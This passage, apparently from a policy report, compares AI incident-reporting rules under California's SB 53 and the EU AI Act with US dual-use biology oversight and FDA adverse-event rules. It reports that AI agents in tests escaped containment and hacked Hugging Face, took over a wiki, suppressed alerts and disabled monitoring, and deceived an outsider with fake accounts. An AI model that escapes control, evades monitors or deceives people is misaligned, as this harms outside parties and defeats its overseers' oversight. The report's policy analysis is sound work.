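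OpenAI's own statements support the case for reporting on grounds of catastrophic risk. The company called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", which a regulator could reasonably treat as an admission that the risk had risen. But these statements and findings appeared on 26 August, and a 15-day deadline counted from the 19 July alert would have expired on 3 August. The right to amend a report later helps only if the developer has already decided that it must file one.

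### When the clock would have started

If the breach had qualified, the deadline would have depended on what counts as discovery. If the clock started with the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's public statement two days later would have met even New York's 72-hour limit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's August account, its own staff made the connection and then notified Hugging Face. When a deadline runs from discovery, settling a disagreement like this requires the company's internal records.

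The OpenAI team saw a separate event in late May. Agents had got around their isolation, but nobody outside the company had yet suffered a serious attack, so this was a precursor in the sense used earlier. If the law had required companies to report precursors within 15 days, California would have heard about the problem by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. A legal deadline would at least have given someone at the company a reason to ask about such behaviour, but it might not have led to an earlier response, because the team that saw the behaviour would still have had to recognise its importance and pass it on.

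Developers also can't report incidents they don't detect. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the law requires only reporting, a developer that does not monitor its tests will have less to report than one that does.

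### What OpenAI reported in Europe

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI evidently thought it should report this one, as it notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The report was due on 25 July under the EU Code of Practice, which set a five-day limit, counted from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff made the connection.

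The doubt about future incidents arises because the Act defines an incident as serious only if it leads to one of four results. The attack on Hugging Face did visible damage to another company, which supports the argument that it caused serious harm to property. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a monitor whose contents are not the organisation's official views, likewise classes the event as an incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. If Hugging Face's defences had held, the agents' escape would have revealed just as much about OpenAI's controls, but there would have been no obvious result to report.

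Two other OpenAI incidents soon tested this limit. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described how the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied.

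Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) included his remark in a story about the wiki but did not make clear which incident the report concerned. The Next Web, citing Reuters, took it to be the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents, but Regnier's remark is consistent with either version.

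In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws.

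Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, which the Act's wording allows. OpenAI owed no report if its description of the RubyGems episode is correct. If the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, OpenAI could still say that an attempt is not one of the four results.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office could formally request information from companies instead of relying on what they chose to send. It sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In July the Commission could not yet fine a provider for failing to report a serious incident. The Next Web reports that it can now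 impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete answers.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the inquiries covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. A summary of that story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office wrote to the companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones.

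### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The Commission may have been asking about events that the Act does not cover. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, sets out the case against coverage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. On cep's reading, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was voluntary.

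However, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, and that OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI does not describe Sol as a prototype. If Sol was on the European market by then, the exclusion covers only part of what happened. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could answer that it set up a closed test and the agents left it.

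Whatever the right interpretation, excluding tests would seriously weaken a reporting rule, because it would leave out the period when a model may be most likely to cause an incident. Developers often remove safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the settings of its public product.

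California's law has no such gap, because it applies from the start of training, though its injury requirement still excludes most incidents in testing.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British institute

Models from developers other than OpenAI also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

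The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that the Anthropic and Meta breakouts did not trigger SB 53 either. The deception trigger fits Anthropic's cases particularly poorly because they involved no concealment. Google's case would not trigger the law either, unless its models had deceived the company or injured someone. In Europe, a break-in at an outside company could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, except for Meta, which did not sign it. All three companies could raise the objection about models in testing.

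In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its safeguards were off. The institute said no harm resulted. SB 53 did not require the institute to report the incident because the institute is not a frontier developer. Anthropic could have owed a report only under the law's deception trigger, which applies when a model deceives its developer, but here the model deceived a member of the public.

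| Incident | Who disclosed or found it | Duty under SB 53 | Duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | None, in the state's view | OpenAI reported it; some lawyers doubt that it had to |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | No apparent duty without injury | Unclear; accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | No apparent duty without injury | Unclear; no formal report by 18 September |
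| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Not triggered | Possible, if the breaches were serious and the Act covers tests |
| Break-in during Meta's test | Meta | Not triggered | Possible under the Act alone, since Meta did not sign the Code |
| Break-ins by Google's Gemini | Google confirmed them | No apparent duty without injury | Possible, on the same conditions as Anthropic |
| British test of Claude Mythos 5 | UK AI Security Institute | None apparent; the model deceived an outsider | None apparent; no listed result |

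In both cases that outside researchers discovered, the agents had left traces on public websites. An incident confined to a developer's own network would leave no such traces.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law OpenAI had not supported before the governor signed it. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and would strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

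The monitoring duty addresses a real weakness, since OpenAI's own monitors were not running on the tests that led to the breach. But the company's definition of a serious incident is narrow. As The Next Web quotes it, the duty would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is generous, because it does not require harm to have occurred. The two conditions after it exclude a great deal:

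- The agents' week inside OpenAI's own network would not count, because no third party was involved.
- The German wiki would probably not count, because a site open to public editing has few controls to bypass and little confidential information to lose.
- The precursors of late May would count only if someone judged that they could lead to an attack on an outsider.
- A model that deceived its own developer, or gave dangerous help with biology, would need a different provision.

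This definition fits the Hugging Face breach well but fits little else. It would also create a duty to monitor, and requiring a developer to report a qualifying incident would still take a trigger that did not depend on injury.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller rivals. He also allows that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had warned the governor a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. This objection is stronger against continuous monitoring, which uses staff and computing power, than against a short report after an incident.

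Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to adopt the narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety testing of some models before release. Wiener has a point about the outcome, but SB 1047 was a much larger measure than was needed to make the Hugging Face breach reportable. Restoring the triggers that SB 53 lost in its last weeks as a bill would have been enough.

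### Below the threshold and in court

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to investigate. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint, brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state wants the court to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

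OpenAI has not conceded any of this. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, had publicly disclosed only 27, and refused to give detailed information about all of them. The state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These are one side's allegations, and many of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. Still, the state learned the number only through an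 investigation that began after a well-publicised attack. Short reports of each loss of control would have given it the number, and some idea of how serious the incidents were, much earlier.

Other states also lacked basic information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are demanding more openness about the breach. It describes the model as "released", although OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype.

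The lawsuit may also make companies less willing to volunteer information. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission, in early October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that publishes such findings gives prosecutors material that a more secretive rival would keep to itself. Requiring every developer to report them reduces that disadvantage.

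The emergency office's conclusion is compatible with the Attorney General's lawsuit. Whether the breach met SB 53's reporting threshold depended mainly on whether it had injured anyone, while the lawsuit concerns whether OpenAI's practices were unfair, deceptive or a public nuisance. The court could find that the breach involved unlawful conduct even if it was below the threshold, or it could find that OpenAI broke no law.

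## Flagging hazardous work in advance: dual-use biology research

The AI laws now in force mostly apply only after an event, usually an injury. The US government has tried since 2012 to identify hazardous biology research before it begins, though the planned work is lawful. Scientists whose project fits a published description must tell their institution and the agency that funds them. For most of the period since 2012, the project could then go ahead with extra precautions.

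It is difficult to describe which research should be flagged. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. In the 2012 presentation *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Patterson, an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, accepted that most life-science research conceivably fits this definition. The policies therefore cover a much smaller set, called dual-use research of concern.

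### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing many birds and had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, wanted to know how the virus might change to spread that way. They mutated it until it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how flu spreads among humans.

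Officials raised the alarm in late 2011, when the papers had already been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. They asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, to review the drafts. The board had no legal power over publication. In November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and mutation data that would let a reader repeat the work. In January 2012 the authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

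The board changed its mind in March, after the authors had revised their papers and clarified that Fouchier's virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. It unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It backed full publication of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, although, according to Patterson's slides, the majority still wanted changes to its text.

The work reached this stage without anyone having to evade a rule. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the controversy revealed that the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic pathogen. Because concern arose only at publication, the board could advise on little except what to publish. The viruses already existed, so it was too late to ask for a safer experiment.

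### A listed agent, a listed effect, then a judgement

The government issued its first general policy at the end of that month. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2012) told funding agencies to review their projects with a two-part test. The first part is largely factual. A project falls within it if it uses one of 15 named agents and toxins, among them H5N1, Ebola, anthrax and smallpox, and if it produces, aims to produce or "is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects:

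- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing the species or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent on the list.

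In the second part, reviewers judge whether the project can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A project is research of concern only if it meets both parts.

The list and the judgement each make up for a weakness in the other. A list of agents and effects is quick to check, but it also flags much ordinary work, such as a study of how a germ becomes resistant to a drug. Judgement can clear that work, but relying on judgement alone would require every biologist to imagine how a criminal might use each result, and Patterson warned that scientific training does not teach this. The same slides describe the decision as more of a judgement call than the reviews scientists already knew, such as those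 for animal experiments.

The government also had a practical reason for keeping the list short. The National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of official answers to common questions, explains that such oversight was new to many institutions and that the government would consider widening the scope later. The answers accompanied a 2014 policy that applied the same test to universities and other institutions. Any institution that took federal money for life-science research had to screen all its work with the 15 agents, whoever paid for it.

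Neither policy made research of concern illegal. The NIH says in its answers that the label does not by itself mean that scientists should not do or publish the work, and that such research is often vitally important. The label leads to a risk assessment and a plan, which might change the experiment's design, add security or settle in advance how to publish. Under the 2012 policy, refusing or ending funding is among the last resorts. Older rules already governed who could possess the 15 agents and how they secured them, but did not cover information, which was the main worry in the H5N1 case.

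Epstein concludes that the 2012 policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments had it existed when the teams proposed them, because it lists both the virus and greater transmissibility. This is an easy case because the teams were trying to produce the listed effect, so nobody had to predict it. An earlier threshold would have prompted the argument while the funder could still ask for a different experiment or agree on a plan for publication. It probably would not have stopped the work, which NIH considered very important. Epstein objects that the policy held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much smaller risks.

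A stricter rule followed in February 2013, when the Department of Health and Human Services set seven mandatory conditions for funding experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that the same virus could evolve naturally. Otherwise the laboratory would be creating a threat that people would never have faced. The principle is sensible, but it would have been hard to apply to the ferret experiments in advance, because they were meant to answer a question close to whether H5N1 could evolve in this way.

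### How many projects the test caught

Few figures are available. In *US issues new rules for university germ research*, an Associated Press report, Neergaard (2014) quotes Patterson saying that the government had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found that a handful met the criteria. Even on a generous reading of "a handful", that is no more than a few per cent.

This low rate supports the two-part design, since a rule based on the agents alone would have sent hundreds of projects to full review to find a few. But it doesn't show that reviewers identified the right projects. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 paper on why assessments had found so little, noted that major British funders had adopted review procedures in 2005, but that little had been said publicly about how anyone made such assessments in practice. The count could be low because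 dangerous projects are rare or because reviewers seldom recognise them.

Later evidence suggests that many institutions believe they do some of this work. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a 2024 survey of American institutions, 123 of 350 respondents said their workplace conducted research subject to the policy, including 28 of 54 in government and 5 of 29 in commercial organisations. The survey counted respondents rather than projects, so these numbers are compatible with a handful of projects in several hundred. Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report such research. They may do more of it, but larger teams may also be better at noticing it.

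Hazardous projects were hard to count even when the government halted their funding. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), an NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects. The service could not be certain which of the 36 projects first identified had stopped. It also found that no single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents, so there is little data on how often a dangerous microbe might escape.

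### What the list left out

SARS and MERS were not among the 15 agents. Neergaard quoted Rebecca Moritz, who managed this kind of research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as expecting the government to expand the list eventually. Moritz's campus was already looking beyond it. The government published the institutional policy, with its screening list, on 24 September 2014. About three weeks later, on 17 October, it announced a pause in funding for some experiments on SARS and MERS.

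The 2013 conditions had the same weakness. The department wrote them for H5N1 and had to extend them that August after another strain, H7N9, killed people in China. An agency can amend a list, but it usually does so after somebody has noticed the new danger.

Triggers that describe an effect, such as "enhance", have a different problem because they need a baseline. The Congressional Research Service describes an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers inserted spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus, and the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the study. Others replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the change had not enhanced transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause did not apply. California's deception trigger for AI, which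 requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", raises the same question of what to compare the model with.

### The 2024 policy's two categories

In May 2024 the White House replaced the short list with two categories of research. Category 1 kept the structure of the older test, including the final judgement about misuse, but expanded the list from 15 agents to all pathogens and toxins under the government's select agent rules, plus other high-risk pathogens. Category 2 covered research reasonably anticipated to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and required review above the funding agency.

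The government also adjusted its definition of concern. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) quotes the new wording, under which the results must be open to harmful use "with no, or only minor, modification". Under the older wording, the test was whether someone could "directly" misapply them.

The standard for predicting an experiment's result was whether it was "reasonably anticipated." The phrase came from the older policies, and the 2024 text defined it to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with more than trivial likelihood. They did not need to be confident, but an outcome that was technically possible and highly unlikely did not count. This standard suits a reporting threshold well because it does not depend on the scientist's intent and a reviewer can test it by asking other experts. The assessment was also to continue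 after the proposal stage. COGR, an association of research institutions, told its members that investigators would have to reconsider a project's category throughout the research.

Reactions to the new text were fairly good. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of government policy on such research, gave it an A minus. Lipsitch found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would get no detailed information about the risky projects. Epstein had a more serious objection, that the 2024 policy had dropped the condition that nature could plausibly produce the pathogen.

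### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are harmless. The order targeted changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts called its wording vague and broad enough to curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefit.

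NIH's response supports that criticism. In June 2025, it announced that it would end support for covered projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others (National Institutes of Health, 2025). Many of the suspended projects were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, 12 of which had been flagged under the order's category for making a microbe resistant to treatment. An NIH official's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. Scientists protested in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that research under the pause already received close review.

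The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as a move from lists to risk. Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research in fact keeps a list of seven effects that closely follows the list of 2012. The main changes are these:

- The list of agents has gone, so the policy can apply to any microbe that causes harm.
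- The exception for research with a clinical or agricultural justification has gone from the effect on immunity.
- The judgement about misuse has become a judgement about whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which also covers accidents.
- Research that meets the definition can no longer receive federal funds.

A project counts if it seeks or achieves one of the effects, or has "a substantial risk" of doing so. Work that only has the potential to produce an effect is a separate class, and may receive funds after an independent body has reviewed it. The policy does not define a substantial risk, but it defines "has the potential" in nearly the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". The policy therefore requires review when the likelihood of an effect is more than trivial and prohibits the work when that likelihood is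 substantial, and two careful scientists could easily classify the same experiment differently.

Lipsitch, who wanted tighter rules, said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

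The tuberculosis suspensions show why the list of agents mattered. The 2012 test did not cover studies of drug resistance in tuberculosis, because the bacterium was not one of the 15 listed agents. Without the list, the decision depends entirely on a judgement about consequences, and officials under political pressure may not clear a project that looks bad on paper. Broad wording also does much more harm when it leads to a ban than when it only requires a notice. Sending a two-page notice about a harmless project takes a scientist an afternoon, but a halt in funding may end the project. The critics' complaints about breadth are therefore strong against the suspensions but considerably weaker against a duty to notify.

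### A notice within 24 hours

The 2026 policy also contains an event-based reporting duty that is stricter than anything in the AI laws. Scientists must keep checking whether their federally funded work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it may, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This duty applies even if nobody has been infected or exposed, whereas California requires loss of control of an AI model to be reported only if there has been an injury.

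A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funds for up to five years. But a scientist who reports one must halt the work and may never be allowed to resume it. Because the same definition is used for the report and the ban, scientists have a motive to interpret an ambiguous result as harmless.

The policy partly counters this by requiring everyone who applies for funds to state in writing whether the project qualifies, and by allowing the independent review body to audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. The AI laws have no equivalent check on a developer's decision that an event was not reportable, although Illinois's auditors might come across such a decision.

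### What is in force in late 2026

The July 2026 policy has replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the suspension that began in 2025 continues until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell in mid-November, and keeps flagged projects paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. It is unclear whether NIH met that deadline. A Chinese report in September, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), said 40 projects were still paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

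The table applies each rule to a proposal for the ferret experiments.

| Rule | Likely result for the H5N1 experiments |
|---|---|
| Before March 2012 | No general policy; concern arose when the papers reached the journals |
| 2012 and 2014 policies | Risk assessment and a mitigation plan, with refusal of funds a last resort |
| 2013 conditions for H5N1 | Review by the health department against seven mandatory conditions |
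| October 2014 pause | No funding unless urgently necessary for public health or national security |
| 2024 policy | Probably Category 2, with high-level review |
| 2026 policy | Almost certainly no federal funding |

Purely computational research is mostly outside the 2026 policy. Scientists may use software to design a new pathogen unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, but nobody has to report an AI model merely because it could help design a pathogen.

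### Capability thresholds and promises to notify

AI developers' safety frameworks define capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Like the biology policies, such a threshold identifies a hazard while the work is still lawful and before anyone is hurt. It becomes a reporting trigger only if the developer also promises to tell somebody when a model reaches the threshold.

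Few AI companies had promised to report dangerous capabilities to government by late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their commitments. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its baseline safeguards, called ASL-2. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities where doing so would make frontier AI safer. It would first have to assess that a model had reached one of its critical capability levels and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

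Anthropic's trigger for notifying the government was better than Google's because it applied even if the new safeguards worked, so the government would learn that the ability existed. Under Google's wording, a company that believed it had mitigated the risk had no reason to notify anyone, and an outsider would most want to check that belief. As the institute quotes them, neither promise set a deadline or specified what the notice should contain, and a company can rewrite its own framework. California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are the nearest legal equivalent.

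The institute also describes Chinese rules that require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. Because this duty applies only to unlawful content, it would not cover a dangerous ability that has produced none. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had gone further and set up a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours about particular risks, such as biological or cyber risks.

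Companies have promised more to each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the firms that signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers three kinds of information relevant to national security and public safety:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security;
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or their manipulation;
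- capabilities of concern that could cause large-scale harm to society.

None of these categories requires an injury or a broken law. In the hypothetical weekend escape, the hole in the sandbox could be a vulnerability under the agreement, and the agent's skill at finding such holes could be a capability of concern. The agreement's list of subjects is a better start for a reporting rule than California's four triggers. But the warnings go to other companies, and the institute found the details of how firms use the agreement unclear. A warning could spread among developers without reaching any public authority.

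### Where the comparison with biology fails

A biologist can usually name the microbe and the intended effect in a grant application. A company about to train a model knows its size, data and budget, but often learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. Rules for flagging hazardous AI work in advance therefore have to rely on a proxy, usually computing power. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the Act's computing threshold. This trigger is clear and applies before training ends, but the Commission learns only that a large model is coming, not what it will be able to do.

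"Reasonably anticipated" is also harder to apply to AI. The standard works when experts share expectations about what an experiment will do, and virologists can base theirs on decades of results. AI experts have less evidence when a new model is larger than any before it. Further training, better tools or a cleverer prompt may also bring out an ability that the first tests missed, so a finding that a model is below a threshold can go out of date even if the model itself hasn't changed.

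Biology produces surprises too, so the difference is one of degree. The Congressional Research Service points out that experiments can unintentionally make a virus more virulent or transmissible, and the 24-hour notice exists for such results. That duty is a better model for AI than screening proposals. Under a similar duty, a developer would test its model at set points during training and before internal use, and the reporting period would start when a result first suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. The tests would have to be compulsory, like the monitoring that OpenAI proposed to California.

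Biology policy also relies on federal grants. Scientists comply because they want the money, and the government mostly lacks that leverage over AI companies. Even in biology this leaves a gap. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, and Epstein notes that covering privately funded research would take new regulations or legislation. Frontier AI developers pay for their training runs mainly with private money, so a duty to flag hazardous models in advance would need a statute from the start.

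## Grading events by severity, cause and surprise: drug and device safety

Drug and device makers report events that have already happened, whereas scientists working under the biology rules predict what an experiment will do. Many patients in a cancer trial will die or go into hospital whatever the drug does, so a regulator that received an urgent report of every case would learn little from most of them. American drug trials therefore use a three-part test: a company must send an urgent report when an event is serious, unexpected and suspected to be a reaction to the drug. The rules for medical devices also cover some faults that have not hurt anyone.

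### Serious, unexpected and suspected

The drug regulation defines an adverse event as any harmful medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Most adverse events are never reported urgently, because an event has to meet all three criteria of severity, cause and surprise.

An event is **serious** if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. It can also be serious if it may require treatment to prevent one of those outcomes, such as an allergic attack that needs intensive care in an emergency room. An event counts as serious if either the company or the doctor running the patient's trial site considers it serious, even if the other disagrees.

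An event is **unexpected** if it is not listed in the investigator's brochure, which the company gives trial doctors and which describes the reactions already known or suspected with the drug. It is also unexpected if the brochure lists only something milder or vaguer. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes. Reactions seen only in animals or with related drugs stay unexpected until they occur in people taking this drug.

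**Suspected** means that there is "evidence to suggest a causal relationship" between the drug and the event. One case can be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are. A rare event that isn't strongly associated with drugs, such as a torn tendon, may take more than one case. If the event is common among patients even without the drug, the company has to show that it happens more often in those who took it.

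The FDA's guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) describes the decision about cause as usually the hardest of the three. It also distinguishes "expected" from "anticipated", which companies had confused. A reaction is expected if the brochure lists it, while an event is anticipated if the patients' illness or age makes it likely. A death from cancer in a cancer trial is anticipated, but it is unexpected under the regulation because the brochure does not list it as an effect of the drug. Since the death is also serious, only the test of cause keeps it out of the urgent reports.

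The company has 15 days to send a report to the FDA and to every doctor giving the drug in its trials. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the company must notify the FDA within seven days. The two periods start at different times, as described earlier.

The 15-day duty also covers findings that involve no patient in the trial. According to the eCFR, a company must report animal or laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer. It must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction it already knew about.

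### One case with the facts changed

Suppose a company is testing a new ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug. Two days after the first dose, a patient's face and tongue swell, a reaction called angioedema, and the hospital keeps the patient overnight. The patient is never in immediate danger. The brochure mentions angioedema as a side effect of related drugs, but nobody has seen it with this one. The company checks whether the patient received the drug or a placebo and finds it was the drug.

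The company must report the case within 15 days. The case is serious because the patient was hospitalized, and the side effect counts as unexpected even though related drugs cause it. One case is enough evidence of cause because angioedema is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. The table changes one fact in this case at a time.

| Changed fact | Urgent report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient received the placebo | No | The drug cannot have caused the swelling |
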